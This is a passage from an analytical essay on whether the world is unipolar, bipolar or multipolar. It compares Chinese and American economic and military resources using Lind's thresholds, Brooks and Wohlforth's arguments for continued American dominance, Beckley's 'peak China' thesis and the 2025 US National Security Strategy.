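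Since then the ratio has changed less than one would expect from China's reputation as a rising military power. It was about 31 percent in 2016, 32 percent in 2020 and 31 percent in 2024. Half of the increase to 35 percent in 2025 came from a 7.4 percent rise in Chinese spending, and half from a fall in American spending. Nan Tian of SIPRI, quoted by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, expects the American decline to be short-lived, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. If Chinese spending grows by another 7 percent, the ratio will stay at about 35 percent.

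China's build-up looks steadier in constant prices. Between 2016 and 2025, China's spending rose by 62 percent and America's by 11 percent. Projecting back from 2025 at those rates implies that China's spending was 24 percent of America's in 2016, and that the crossing came in about that year instead of 2013. The two methods give different results because prices rose faster in America than in China over those years, and the yuan lost value against the dollar.

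Price differences between the countries have a larger effect. The crude adjustment applied to Russia raises China's 2025 budget from $336 billion to about $700 billion, or 74 percent of America's. On that basis, China's spending passed 23 percent of America's in 2007 or 2008 and the historical median of 48 percent in about 2015. The true figure is probably lower, because advanced weapons are not as cheap in China as everyday services. Lind cites an estimate that a proper adjustment would add "well over $100 billion", which would bring China to at least 46 percent. China's defence budget also omits some items, such as the coast guard, which confronts Philippine and Japanese vessels in disputed waters but belongs to the internal security forces.

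The dates can now be put together.

| Basis | Composite passes 8% | Composite passes 15% | Military spending passes 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind's data (PPP) | 2002 | not given | not given |
| PPP | 2008 | 2011 | 2007–2008 |
| Market exchange rates | 2014 | never | about 2013 |

A state has to pass both tests, so the later date counts. China became a great power in 2008 if both are measured at PPP, or in 2014 if both are measured at market exchange rates. The historical thresholds mix the two measures, since Lind's economic data are at PPP and most of the old military budgets are at exchange rates. Using the same mix for China gives a date of about 2013, when its military spending reached the threshold, several years after its economy had.

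Lind's date of 2002 is too early for the start of bipolarity, and Lind does not use it that way. In 2002 China spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on its military.

### What the money bought

SIPRI has recorded an increase in Chinese military spending in each of the past 31 years, the longest run of any country in its database. China's forces have changed enough in that time to suggest that it has not wasted most of the money. Its air force has gone from flying MiG-21s, a Soviet design from the 1950s, to flying the J-20, a stealth fighter that China builds itself. According to SIPRI, in 2025 China tested prototypes of two more advanced combat aircraft, and its H-20 strategic bomber became available for initial operations.

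China has the world's largest navy by number of ships. The Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in 2024, against just under 300 in the American fleet. American ships are much bigger on average, and the American fleet weighs about twice as much, so Lind is mistaken in calling the Chinese navy the largest by tonnage. China has three aircraft carriers, not four as Lind writes, and the United States has eleven. The third Chinese carrier, the *Fujian*, entered service only in November 2025.

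China's conventional missiles have no American equivalent. The same Pentagon report estimated that China had about 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles, which can reach American bases in Japan, and 500 intermediate-range ones, which can reach Guam. China aims them using more satellites than any country except the United States has. Lind concludes that in a war the United States would have great difficulty bringing effective force into East Asia.

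China's nuclear arsenal has grown fastest of all. In 2021 Kupchan put it at roughly 350 warheads, against 3,750 in the American stockpile. By the start of 2025 the usual estimate was 600, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China previously had so few warheads that its leaders could not be certain any would survive an American first strike. A force of several hundred, many of them on mobile launchers or in new silo fields, removes most of that doubt. China has expanded its conventional and nuclear forces together, although by Monteiro's argument a more secure nuclear force should make it feel safe enough to stop arming.

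It is uncertain how well these forces would fight. China last went to war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has never attempted the kind of joint air, sea and land operation that an invasion of Taiwan would require. Chinese leaders complain of "peace disease". In 2025 an anti-corruption campaign removed several senior officers and arms industry officials, although SIPRI found no sign that it slowed military spending.

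China could also spend far more on defence than it does. The Soviet Union matched American military spending by devoting 12 to 14 percent of its GDP to defence. China could match it with about 4.9 percent of its GDP at market rates, or 2.3 percent if the crude price adjustment is right, which is a smaller share than the United States spends. China's present spending is therefore closer to a choice than to a limit. This capacity to spend more is the main difference between the two challengers, and it helps to answer the question the Soviet case left open, of how to judge a rich state that arms lightly.

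### From great power to superpower

Passing the threshold makes China a great power, but the world is bipolar only if China also meets Morgenthau's condition of being well ahead of the next state down.

In a 2018 book on the return of bipolarity, the Norwegian scholar Øystein Tunsjø argued that the Soviet Union counted as a superpower because it was far ahead of Britain, the third-ranking power. Other writers had defined superpowers by particular attributes, such as alliances, nuclear weapons, global reach or control of their own region, but Tunsjø found that none of these on its own identified the superpowers of the Cold War. By his measure, a new superpower could be well behind the United States, provided that every other country was well behind the new superpower.

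Other scholars reached the same view around the same time, though they used different evidence. Yan dated the start of the bipolar world to 2019. Kupchan noted that India, which he ranked third in military spending, spent only 29 percent as much as China in 2020, and that Japan's GDP was 34 percent of China's. China's research and development spending rose from 47 percent of the American level in 2010 to 84 percent in 2019, while Japan spent 36 percent as much as China. Kupchan admitted that the military balance was lopsided, with at least 65 American overseas bases against one Chinese base, in Djibouti. He expected the two countries to compete mainly in trade, finance and technology.

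Most of these announcements came five to ten years after China crossed the thresholds. Some delay is natural, because scholars wait for several years of data and for governments to change their behaviour. The United States defined China as its "pacing challenge" in its 2022 defence strategy. A date based on resources will usually be earlier than one based on conduct. Someone who, like Monteiro, looks for open competition would choose a year closer to 2018 than to 2013.

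John Mearsheimer, another American realist, also thought in 2019 that unipolarity was over, but he called the new system multipolar because he counted Russia as a pole. He defines a great power as a state that can "put up a serious fight" in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. This standard is easier to meet than Monteiro's, which requires sustained operations in a distant region, because a state can put up a serious fight on its own territory.

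### Two poles or several

*The Multipolar Mirage*, which Lind wrote in December 2025, argues that no middle power is a pole, because none passes both the economic and the military thresholds. Lind was responding partly to the many politicians and commentators who call the world multipolar because countries such as Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have become more important and now bargain with both Washington and Beijing. Lind accepts that these countries have gained, but does not count a group of countries as a pole. Middle powers produced about 15 percent of world GDP in 1990 and 30 percent in 2022, and their share of military spending rose from 7 to 15 percent.

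The four countries closest to passing fail for different reasons. Germany and Japan have large enough economies but spend too little on their militaries. On SIPRI's figures for 2025, Japan's military spending was 7 percent of America's and Germany's was 12 percent, up from the 7 percent Lind gave for Germany two years earlier. Germany has promised to spend 3.5 percent of its GDP on its military by 2029. At its present GDP that would be about $177 billion, or 19 percent of current American spending, which is still below the threshold.

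India has enough people and a large enough total GDP to be a pole, but it is too poor per person. Lind puts its composite ratio at 6 percent, and its military spending was 10 percent of America's in 2025. Lind still considers India the most likely third pole. Japan's composite ratio rose from 6 to 21 percent in the 1960s, and China's quadrupled in twelve years, so a country at India's level can pass the threshold within about a decade if it grows fast enough.

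Russia is hard to classify because its composite is just above the threshold, but its military spending, which reached 20 percent of America's in 2025, is below the required 23 percent. If the rouble rose by another 15 percent against the dollar, Russia would pass both tests without buying any more weapons, in the middle of a war that has gone badly for it. Tunsjø considers the gap between China and the powers below it essential, and the war has narrowed that gap. Russia's military spending is now 57 percent of China's at market rates, and nearly three-quarters after the crude adjustment for prices.

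China is still well ahead of Russia on economic measures, with a composite ratio four or five times as high and a GDP almost eight times as large at market rates. Russia's military spending is also at a wartime level that may not last. On balance, the claim that there are two poles and not three is sound, but it depends on a judgement about which kinds of power last, which Lind's thresholds do not cover.

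### How firm the thresholds are

In the interview with Kot, Lind answers the objection that a low threshold produces too many poles by saying that a state has to pass both the economic and military tests. During the Cold War, Britain, France and West Germany had great-power economies but did not turn enough of their wealth into military power. China had a huge army but a very weak economy. Only the United States and the Soviet Union passed both tests.

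The answer works for counting poles, but it creates a problem for how Lind built the test. Lind takes as ground truth a list of great powers for 1950 to 1990 that includes Britain, France, West Germany and China. If these states fail the test, it does not reproduce the list it was built from. Some failures are unavoidable, because Lind's threshold is the bottom of the middle half of the listed powers' observations, so a quarter of the observations on each measure must fall below it.

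Including these states also lowers the military threshold. Four states over five decades supply about twenty of the 92 military observations, and nearly all of those observations are probably among the lowest. Lind acknowledges that scholars agree less about this period, and that some leave China off the list.

By a rough calculation, removing twenty observations from below the 23 percent threshold would raise it to somewhere between 23 and 48 percent, probably nearer the top of that range. The threshold is now about the 23rd lowest of 92 observations. With 72 left, it would be the value that is now about 38th lowest, and the current median, 48 percent, lies between the 46th and 47th. China's military spending, at 35 percent, might then no longer qualify at market rates, although it would after even a moderate adjustment for prices.

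The nineteenth-century observations, by contrast, probably raise the military threshold. Britain had the world's leading economy but kept a small army, and France and Russia sometimes spent more on their forces than it did, so the ratios of rivals' military spending to Britain's were high. No leader before the United States combined the largest economy with so large a military budget, so a challenger today faces a harder comparison than Bismarck's Germany did.

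The 92 observations also carry much less information than 92 independent cases would, because they cover only nine countries and two leaders, and a country's position in one decade is a good guide to its position in the next. The history does not support thresholds as precise as 23 percent or 8, which adds several years of uncertainty to any date based on them.

Comparing China with the Soviet Union alone avoids the disputed list of poles, because everyone agrees that the Soviet Union was one. At PPP, China's GDP passed the Soviet peak, 44 percent of American GDP, in 2005, and its composite score passed the Soviet score of 16 percent in 2012. At market rates, its GDP passed 44 percent of America's in 2011, but its composite score has never reached the Soviet level. China's military spending is still only about a third of America's, whereas the Soviet Union's matched it.

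## The case that the United States is still the only pole

Brooks and Wohlforth consider the same Chinese economy and military budgets but count only one pole. This is a minority view. In *The Multipolar Delusion*, Mohan (2026) observes that leaders and analysts from Washington to New Delhi routinely call the world multipolar, often as if this were obvious.

Wohlforth's 1999 forecast depended heavily on China taking a very long time to become rich. China grew quickly, but the later version of the argument does not depend on it staying poor. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that GDP has become a misleading measure of power, because a country with a large economy can no longer quickly become a major military power. They expected the United States to remain the only superpower for decades. *The Myth of Multipolarity* made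 the same case to a wider audience in 2023, with newer figures.

### From wealth to weapons

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that no country could now repeat Germany's rise in the 1930s, from being largely disarmed to conquering most of Europe within a few years. Weapons then were simple enough for an industrial country to design and build quickly. A combat aircraft took roughly five years to develop in the 1960s and ten in the 1990s, and it takes fifteen to twenty today. A military satellite takes about twenty. If China decided this year to match American forces around the world, the results would take most of a generation, even if every programme went well.

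Money does not shorten the wait much, because engineers learn much of what they need by trial and error. A stealth fighter with one bolt out of place shows up on radar, and a jet engine with slightly loose tolerances can burn out. When the 2016 article appeared, China still bought Russian engines for its fighters, and its nuclear attack submarines were roughly comparable to American ones of the 1950s. China had advanced fastest in missiles, which are easier to learn to make. Armed forces also have to use their weapons together, which requires good information and junior officers who can make their own decisions. China's centralised command discourages that independence.

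Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli tested the argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) by comparing two attempts to copy a leading power's best weapon. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought*, despite serious obstacles. China has struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, even though it could draw on a globalised economy and cyber espionage. Stolen designs don't contain the experience that engineers need to build from them. Two cases make the argument plausible but cannot show how long copying now takes.

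The existing gap also matters, because countries build up ships, aircraft, bases and skills over many years of spending. From 2000 to 2014 the United States spent $8.7 trillion on its armed forces and China spent $1.5 trillion, or 17 percent as much. Since 2016 China's annual spending has been between 31 and 35 percent of America's, so relative to the United States it has been adding to its forces about twice as fast as before. If that continues, China's accumulated military stock will level off at about a third of America's. To go further, China would have to spend a larger share of its GDP on defence or grow much faster than the United States.

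Brooks and Wohlforth named two developments that would show China overcoming these barriers: mass production of capable jet engines, and relatively quiet nuclear submarines. China has largely achieved the first, and its newer fighters, including the J-20, fly with Chinese engines. Brooks and Wohlforth also noted that China's carrier aircraft could take off only with little fuel or few missiles, a problem that the catapults on the *Fujian* have eased. Submarines have improved less. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth still judged China's twelve nuclear submarines noisy enough for the US Navy to track in deep water, while China could not track the 68 American ones. China took about a decade after the article to replace Russian engines, which is slow by the standards of the 1930s but hard to reconcile with a barrier that would hold everywhere "for decades".

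### Command of the commons

The military argument relies on a standard from Barry Posen's *Command of the Commons* (2003). The commons are the areas that no state owns: the open sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet. A state commands them if it gets far more military use out of them than anyone else, can credibly threaten to deny them to others, and would win a fight over them. Command lets the United States send forces to almost any region and supply them there.

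Posen traced this command to a huge scientific and industrial base, weapons bought over decades, skill in managing large projects, and highly trained people. In 2023, Brooks and Wohlforth quantified his account by comparing American and Chinese equipment in thirteen categories, from nuclear submarines and satellites to transport planes. China had less than 20 percent of the American number in eight of them, and more than a third in only two, military satellites and the combined total of cruisers and destroyers. The count has since shifted a little in China's favour. Its aircraft carriers, for example, have gone from 18 to 27 percent of the American number. But raw counts overstate China's strength, since most American ships and submarines are more capable.

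Posen recognised that command of the commons has limits. Weaker opponents can inflict heavy losses near their own coasts, at low altitude and in cities, which he called contested zones. China's missiles have made the seas around it one of the most dangerous of these zones. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that American ships and aircraft can no longer operate there as they did in the 1990s, but they don't think China will control the area, because the United States, Japan and Taiwan can use mines and mobile missiles against Chinese ships just as China can against American ones. The likely result is a "no man's sea", where neither side can safely use surface ships or aircraft.

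The United States could also fight by blockading China's trade far from the Chinese coast. *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (Beckley 2025) reports an estimate that cutting off trade would cost China 14 to 21 percent of its GDP and the United States 4 to 7 percent. China has no comparable way to hurt the United States without using nuclear weapons.

By this standard China is a regional military power, but the Soviet Union never commanded the commons either. Brooks and Wohlforth treat the Soviet Union as a true peer of the United States partly because its army stood in the middle of Europe, which produced a large share of the world's output, as East Asia does today. They reply that the Soviet Union had already conquered half of Europe, whereas the richest targets near China lie across water. Nazi Germany gained an economy half the size of its own when it conquered France, but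 Taiwan's GDP is less than 5 percent of China's. This is a good reason to think China is less threatening than the Soviet Union was, but it does not explain why China should need global reach to count as a peer when the Soviet Union did not.

### Technology, profits and net resources

Brooks and Wohlforth also want better measures of economic strength than GDP. Chinese spending on research had risen quickly by their 2016 article, but they regard it as an input and look for evidence of output. The figures in the table come from their two articles. Inclusive wealth is a United Nations estimate of everything a country can use to produce income, including buildings, machines, people's skills and natural resources.

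| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of the US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive wealth, 2010 | $144 trillion | $32 trillion | 22% |
| Human capital, 2010 | $100 trillion | $13 trillion | 13% |
| Royalties and licence fees received, early 2010s | $105 billion | under $1 billion | under 1% |
| Royalties received, 2021 | $125 billion | almost $12 billion | just under 10% |
| Share of world high-tech profits, 2023 article | 53% | 6% | 11% |
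| Industries in which its firms earn the most profit, 2023 article | 74% | 11% | 15% |

All these measures put China further behind than GDP does. The royalty figures changed fastest, with China's receipts growing at least twelvefold in about seven years. The most-cited scientific papers were another of their indicators of American dominance in 2016, but in 2022 Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy reported that China had overtaken the United States in the top 1 percent of papers by citations.

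The profit figures have barely changed since 2023. In 2025 Brooks and his former student Ben Vagle published *Command of Commerce*, which argues that GDP hides a large American advantage. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the book reports that American firms earn more than half the profits in key sectors. It also reports that firms from the United States and its allies together earn 84 percent of high-tech profits, while Chinese firms earn 6 percent. These figures come from the same line of research as the 2023 figures, so they do not independently confirm them.

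Profits are a good guide to who controls a technology. Apple designs the iPhone and earns most of the money, while the Chinese workers who assemble it earn $10 or less per phone. If the American government told Apple's suppliers to stop selling to China, many would have to obey. But profits are a poor measure of who could produce more in a long war. Chinese firms often earn little because the state subsidises too many of them and they undercut one another. By Beckley's account, China added five times as much solar capacity in 2023 as the rest of the world combined, at prices below cost. A country that can overproduce ships and drones in the same way has a military advantage that doesn't show up in its share of profits.

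Inclusive wealth has a similar bias because it values skills largely by what people earn. Chinese workers earn much less than Americans, so the measure counts little human capital for China, even where its engineers do the same work as American engineers.

Brooks and Wohlforth also doubt that China's GDP is as large as its government reports. They cite an estimate, based on satellite images of lights at night, that China's growth in recent decades was about a third lower than the official figures. If a country reports 9 percent annual growth for twenty years but grows at 6 percent, its economy ends up 43 percent smaller than reported. An error that large would weaken China's claim a good deal, but at PPP China would still pass Lind's economic threshold.

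Beckley argues that large countries can be weak because contests between states depend on net resources, which are what remains after a state has provided for its people, kept its economy running and protected its territory. Nineteenth-century China had one of the largest economies in the world but lost repeatedly to smaller, more efficient states. By Beckley's count, the side with more net resources has won 70 percent of disputes, 80 percent of wars and every great-power rivalry of the past two centuries.

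Those results show which side tends to win a great-power rivalry, but the loser was still a great power. The Soviet Union had far fewer net resources than the United States and was a pole for more than forty years. As a shortcut for estimating net resources, Beckley uses the same composite measure that Lind uses to argue that China is a pole. They reach opposite conclusions largely because Lind measures GDP at PPP, while Beckley prefers market exchange rates, which reflect what a country can buy abroad.

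### One superpower and one candidate

In their 2016 article, Brooks and Wohlforth argued that counting poles is useful for comparing whole eras but bad for tracking change within one, because it leads people to say either that nothing has changed or that everything has. They admitted that their earlier definition of unipolarity, which required a state "in a class by itself", did not specify how far that state's advantage would have to shrink before the system stopped being unipolar.

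As a replacement, they proposed four categories: great power, emerging potential superpower, potential superpower and superpower. A great power becomes an emerging potential superpower when its economy is large enough for it to seek superpower status, a potential superpower when its technology is also good enough, and a superpower when it has acquired the necessary forces and learned to use them. China was the only emerging potential superpower. They described the system as "1+1+X", meaning one superpower, one emerging potential superpower and some number of great powers.

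Brooks and Wohlforth's ladder describes China better than a simple count does, and other people can check it. Its standard is demanding, since even a China with America's wealth and technology would not be a superpower until it had built a global military and practised with it. Brooks and Wohlforth had objected that Monteiro's definition would keep the world unipolar even if China's economy became ten times the size of America's, so long as China chose not to build global forces. Their own ladder would also leave the world with one superpower in that case, although China would have moved up it.

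By 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth had returned to the word "unipolarity". *The Myth of Multipolarity* calls the period after 1991 "total unipolarity" and the present "partial unipolarity", because China and Russia now test the United States in places where they once would not have dared, but neither can match it. The new term reflects an important change, but it too lacks a lower limit, since the article doesn't specify how far the American lead could shrink before the system became bipolar.

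### Who balances against whom

Brooks and Wohlforth's last main piece of evidence is how other states behave. In earlier centuries, states that feared the strongest power armed against it and allied with one another. Today almost every defensive alliance is with the United States. In 2016 they counted 68 countries with American defence pacts, containing a quarter of the world's people and nearly three-quarters of its economic output. The number has grown since, while China and Russia still have no formal alliance. Even if they formed one, they would not match the United States' ability to fight anywhere in the world, because each can fight only in its own region.

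China has been arming, so the case depends a good deal on what counts as balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth call China's build-up local, because it aims to keep American forces out of nearby seas and does not challenge them elsewhere. Beckley agrees with them about American strength, but in Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, he argued that China had already begun balancing both within Asia and beyond it. He held that the two overlap, because a state that dominates Asia would find it easier to send forces elsewhere. The United States had done much the same in the late nineteenth century, when it pushed other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere while spending about 1 percent of its GDP on defence.

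That precedent is a problem for anyone who dismisses China as a regional power, since the United States went on to become a global one. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that China could do the same. They say a build-up close to home may prepare a country for wider competition or use up the resources it would need for it, and that nobody yet knows which.

The alliances also depend on American decisions. *The Once and Future Superpower* (Dartmouth, 2016) quotes Brooks and Wohlforth as saying that the alliance system would last "unless Washington unwisely decides to throw it away". *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Foreign Policy, January 2026) asked whether formerly friendly states had begun to balance against the United States. If they have, the alliances are weaker evidence of unipolarity than they were in 2023, even though America's own resources are much the same.

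### The exchange of 2023

*Foreign Affairs* printed four replies to *The Myth of Multipolarity* later that year, and only one challenged the count of poles on its own terms. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, repeated that great powers had never been equals, including in technology. The Soviet Union never matched American technology but still counted as a superpower, and Russia and Austria-Hungary were central to European politics in 1914 even though they were backward. Shifrinson argues that a pole needs only enough weapons that are "good enough" to affect other leading states' decisions. He also doubts that the American lead in technology would decide a war, because China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the world's chips.

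Shifrinson also took American overstretch as evidence against unipolarity. Although the US defence budget was approaching $1 trillion, American officials and experts regularly said that the country could not meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time. The United States was also courting India and Japan as partners against China. Shifrinson argued that a country that dominated the world alone would not be so stretched or need such partners.

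Brooks and Wohlforth replied that these standards would make nearly everyone a pole. Iran and North Korea have influenced American decisions since the 1990s, and Ukraine has fought well against Russia. Britain and France would have qualified early in the Cold War, so even that period would have been multipolar. They accused their critics of a double standard, in which the United States has to succeed everywhere to count as the only pole while its rivals only have to cause trouble to count as poles.

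This answers Shifrinson's wording, which sets no minimum. It is less effective against Lind, whose numerical thresholds exclude Iran, North Korea and Ukraine but include China. Their point about overstretch is stronger. The United States struggled to fight in Iraq and Afghanistan at once in the 2000s, when almost everyone thought the world was unipolar, so a shortage of forces does not by itself show that another pole exists. The reason for the shortage has since changed. A possible war with China would demand far more of the American military than those wars did.

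Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, called their description of American power "correct but beside the point". He argued that polarity now depends partly on how governments see their choices. After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, Japan organised a successor without it, and China later applied to join. Singapore is far too small to be a pole in the usual sense, but it matters in finance, shipping and oil refining. Countries form different groups for different purposes, and no single state can run them all. Kausikan also thought that Americans had less reason to maintain the international order without an equal rival, so allies would gradually seek more independence.

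Brooks and Wohlforth answered that states have always seen that they have choices and used them. If that is what multipolarity means, the term cannot distinguish 2023 from 1995 or 1965. They are right about the definition. Kausikan's observations about allies could still be true, but they concern influence, which can decline even when a country's power resources do not.

Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, asked why only states could be poles. The European Union had a GDP of $17.8 trillion, compared with $19.4 trillion for China and $26.9 trillion for the United States. Its members spent about $214 billion on defence in 2021, while China spent $242 billion in 2022. The EU also issues the second most important reserve currency, sets rules that companies follow worldwide, and has paid much of the cost of keeping Ukraine's government running.

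Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the EU cannot act as one state in a crisis. To do so, it would need unified armed forces under a body that could decide quickly, and its members have never given up enough sovereignty to create such a body. They disagree even about which threats matter most. Slaughter's argument about spending has since become stronger. In 2025 NATO's European members, a group that includes Britain and Turkey but not every EU country, spent two-thirds more on defence than China. If spending were enough, Europe would now have a better claim to be a pole than China has. Hardly anyone makes that claim, which suggests that most people accept Brooks and Wohlforth's point that a pole must be able to act as one state.

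Keohane, an American theorist of cooperation between states, agreed with most of Brooks and Wohlforth's description but doubted its usefulness. He argued that a war between the United States and China would most likely grow out of a dispute over Taiwan, and that comparing the two sides' resources does little to predict whether that will happen. Experts in July 1914, in his view, would have done better to study how a crisis could escalate than to compare armies. His objection concerns the risk of war and doesn't address how long unipolarity will last. Brooks and Wohlforth said that they had never thought polarity explained everything.

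They also pointed out that none of the four denied that the United States was the most powerful country in the world. That is true, but being the most powerful country does not make the United States the only pole. It was also the most powerful country for most of the Cold War, when there were two poles.

Their reply considered a worst case for the United States, in which Russia might conquer about a fifth of Ukraine and China might take Taiwan. They wrote that neither event would transform the balance of power. Russia now holds about a fifth of Ukraine, and that has not made it a second pole.

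### Whether China has peaked

Beckley has long argued that China will not catch up, and since 2021 that its rise is already ending. In *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem*, Brands and Beckley (2021) warned that the United States should prepare for a major war because China was in decline. A country that has grown fast for decades has the means to challenge others, and a long slowdown gives it a motive to do so before its chance passes. Beckley describes such countries in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* as the most dangerous kind of the past 150 years.

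There is substantial evidence that China is slowing down. In *The Stagnant Order*, Beckley reports that falling property prices have destroyed about $18 trillion of Chinese household wealth since 2020 and that total debt exceeds 300 percent of GDP. Only a third of working-age adults have finished high school. Over the next twenty-five years, China's working-age population will shrink by about 240 million, or 24.5 percent, while that of the United States will grow by about eight million. In *China's Moment of Weakness*, Rhodium Group expects economic pressure to make it hard for China to keep modernising its military, though Chinese military spending was still rising in 2025.

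Whether China has already peaked relative to the United States depends on which exchange rate is used. Beckley points to the fall in China's GDP relative to America's since 2020, but this appears only at market rates. At purchasing power parity, China has kept gaining because its real output has grown roughly two percentage points a year faster than America's.

Demography will narrow that difference. Beckley's figures imply that China's workforce will shrink by about 1.1 percent a year while America's grows by 0.15 percent. Output per worker would then have to grow about 1.3 percentage points a year faster in China than in the United States to keep the ratio of the two economies constant. China has recently done better than that, but poorer countries find it easier to grow fast, and this advantage shrinks as they become richer.

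If Beckley is right, a Chinese peak would limit China's further rise but would not undo the rise that has already happened. The Soviet economy stopped gaining on America's in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower until it broke up, so a country can stagnate for a long time and still be a pole. The peak-China claim is therefore better evidence that China won't overtake the United States than that China isn't a second pole.

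Beckley's broader forecast, that no country will rise fast enough to overturn the balance of power, also assumes that no new technology will transform growth. He wrote in October 2025 that most economists expected artificial intelligence to add only about one percentage point to annual growth, and that AI was weak at physical and social work. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. If they raise growth much more than he expected, the countries that lead in AI could pull away from the rest, and a slow-growing workforce would matter less. He noted that American controls on chip exports had left the United States with five times China's AI computing power, so on his figures it would be better placed to benefit.

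Brooks and Beckley both still consider the United States the strongest power. In March 2026, Brooks presented the case for a lasting American economic advantage in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Command of Commerce* (2026), an online talk about his book. Beckley told Tufts Now (2026) the following month that the United States "still has tremendous advantages", but he now puts more weight on its difficulty in using them. He said the country has large ambitions abroad but often fails to provide the means, partly because its wealth and its distance from other powers leave many voters uninterested. He also said it was uncertain whether the political system could cope with debt, slow growth and polarisation.

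Brooks and Wohlforth's case assumes that the United States can turn its lead in technology and profits into ships, missiles and soldiers when it needs them. American politics makes this difficult, much as they find that engineering does in China. By Beckley's account, China already builds more ships than the rest of the world combined.

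## The argument that America gave up the position

Brooks and Wohlforth expected America's alliances to last unless the US government gave them up. Some writers believe it is now doing so, and that unipolarity ended, or is ending, more because of American decisions than because of China's growth.

This argument is almost as old as the unipolar period. In 1999 Wohlforth named American disengagement as the main danger, and in 2002 Krauthammer wrote that the challenge to unipolarity was "not from the outside but from the inside". Krauthammer worried that Americans would give up their power, but did not consider that they might waste it. In the same essay he urged them to "act the superpower" in Iraq, and many people now regard the war there as the worst waste of American power.

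Some who blame American choices say the country squandered its power, above all in Iraq. Others say it chose to stop playing its role, above all since January 2025. Both groups are usually talking about hegemony, which a government can lose within a few years if others become unwilling to follow it. Unipolarity depends on power resources, so it ends only if America's shrink or another state's grow.

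### Power spent in Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove Saddam Hussein and destroy weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned out not to have. In a 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "The Self-Destruction of American Power", Fareed Zakaria dated the beginning of the end of American hegemony to that war. He argued that American leaders had mishandled their position and abused their power, and that the country had then lost interest in the role under Donald Trump.

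The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on the Iraq War and the later campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, not including future care for veterans. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died in the war, and the project estimated that the violence directly killed around 300,000 people in Iraq.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also took money and attention away from other things. The US Navy shrank from 316 ships in 2001 to about 280 in 2007, while the army and marines were fighting. In 2009 the Pentagon stopped buying the F-22 fighter at 187 aircraft, about half as many as the air force wanted, partly because the plane had no use in those wars. George W. Bush had called China a "strategic competitor" when he ran for president, but after the attacks of September 2001 he wanted its help against terrorism. China's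 leader, Jiang Zemin, told a party congress in 2002 that the next twenty years would be a period of strategic opportunity.

But the war cannot explain why China became a candidate for a second pole. Spread over two decades, $1.8 trillion is about half of one percent of American GDP. The American economy would have had to be 2.3 times its actual size to keep China's composite score, measured at purchasing power parity, below Lind's threshold of 8 percent in 2025, and no plausible estimate of the war's cost comes close to that difference.

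The damage to American influence is easier to show. France and Germany opposed the invasion, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth had warned that straining relationships would make American policy harder to carry out later. Krauthammer quoted the warning and mostly dismissed it. Some of the damage was repaired quickly, though. France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009, six years after leading the opposition to the war.

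The effect on American voters lasted longer. Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008 as an early opponent of the Iraq war, and Trump attacked it when he ran in 2016. If the war helped end American leadership, it probably did so mainly by making Americans less willing to lead.

### Trade with China

The Trump administration has accused its predecessors of a different kind of waste, in which American resources helped to build up a rival. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published that December, argues that American leaders of both parties opened the country's markets to China and encouraged companies to move production there because they expected China to join a "rules-based international order". Instead, China "got rich and powerful".

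American demand helped China, but China's rise began before the most important concession, its admission to the World Trade Organization in December 2001. China's GDP at purchasing power parity had already risen from 18 percent of America's in 1991 to 33 percent in 2000. The American market also seems not to have been indispensable. By the administration's own figures, China's exports to the United States have fallen from 4 percent of its GDP in 2017 to slightly over 2 percent, while its economy has kept growing faster than America's.

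A much harsher trade policy in the 1990s might have slowed China, particularly if Europe and Japan had joined in. It might also have given China a reason to arm sooner, which is why Monteiro thought accommodating its growth would prolong the American military lead.

### The role declined

In his first long interview as secretary of state, on 30 January 2025, Marco Rubio told the broadcaster Megyn Kelly that "it's not normal for the world to simply have a unipolar power", in a passage reprinted in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a more restrained foreign policy. He called the unipolar period "an anomaly" produced by the end of the Cold War. He said the world was always going to return to having several great powers, and that the United States now faced China and, to some extent, Russia.

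The remark surprised people because earlier secretaries of state had not talked this way. But it is weak evidence that America gave up its position, because Rubio was describing a change he thought would have happened anyway.

The 2025 National Security Strategy was more of a choice. It rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" and said the United States would stop "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". Wealthy allies would have to "assume primary responsibility for their regions". The Center for Maritime Strategy, an American think tank, called the document the country's first avowedly "post-primacy strategy".

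That label fits only part of what the White House wants. It also wants "the world's most powerful, lethal, and technologically advanced military" and a balance of forces in Asia that favours the United States. It lists the dollar, the technology sector and the alliance network as American advantages, and aims to "strengthen American power and preeminence". It is refusing responsibility for the security of others, which is a large part of hegemony, while trying to keep every resource that made the country a unipole.

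Krauthammer used "isolationism" to mean using American power only for narrow American interests, and he described it as defending the homeland and "putting up barriers to trade and immigration". The tariffs and border controls of 2025 match his description closely, but the administration's conduct in Latin America does not. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) describes a plan to set priorities ruthlessly, with a much more forceful American role in the Western Hemisphere if Congress funds it. In January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Talmadge had already pointed out, in *Breaking down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy*, that the administration's talk of peace fitted badly with its use of force.

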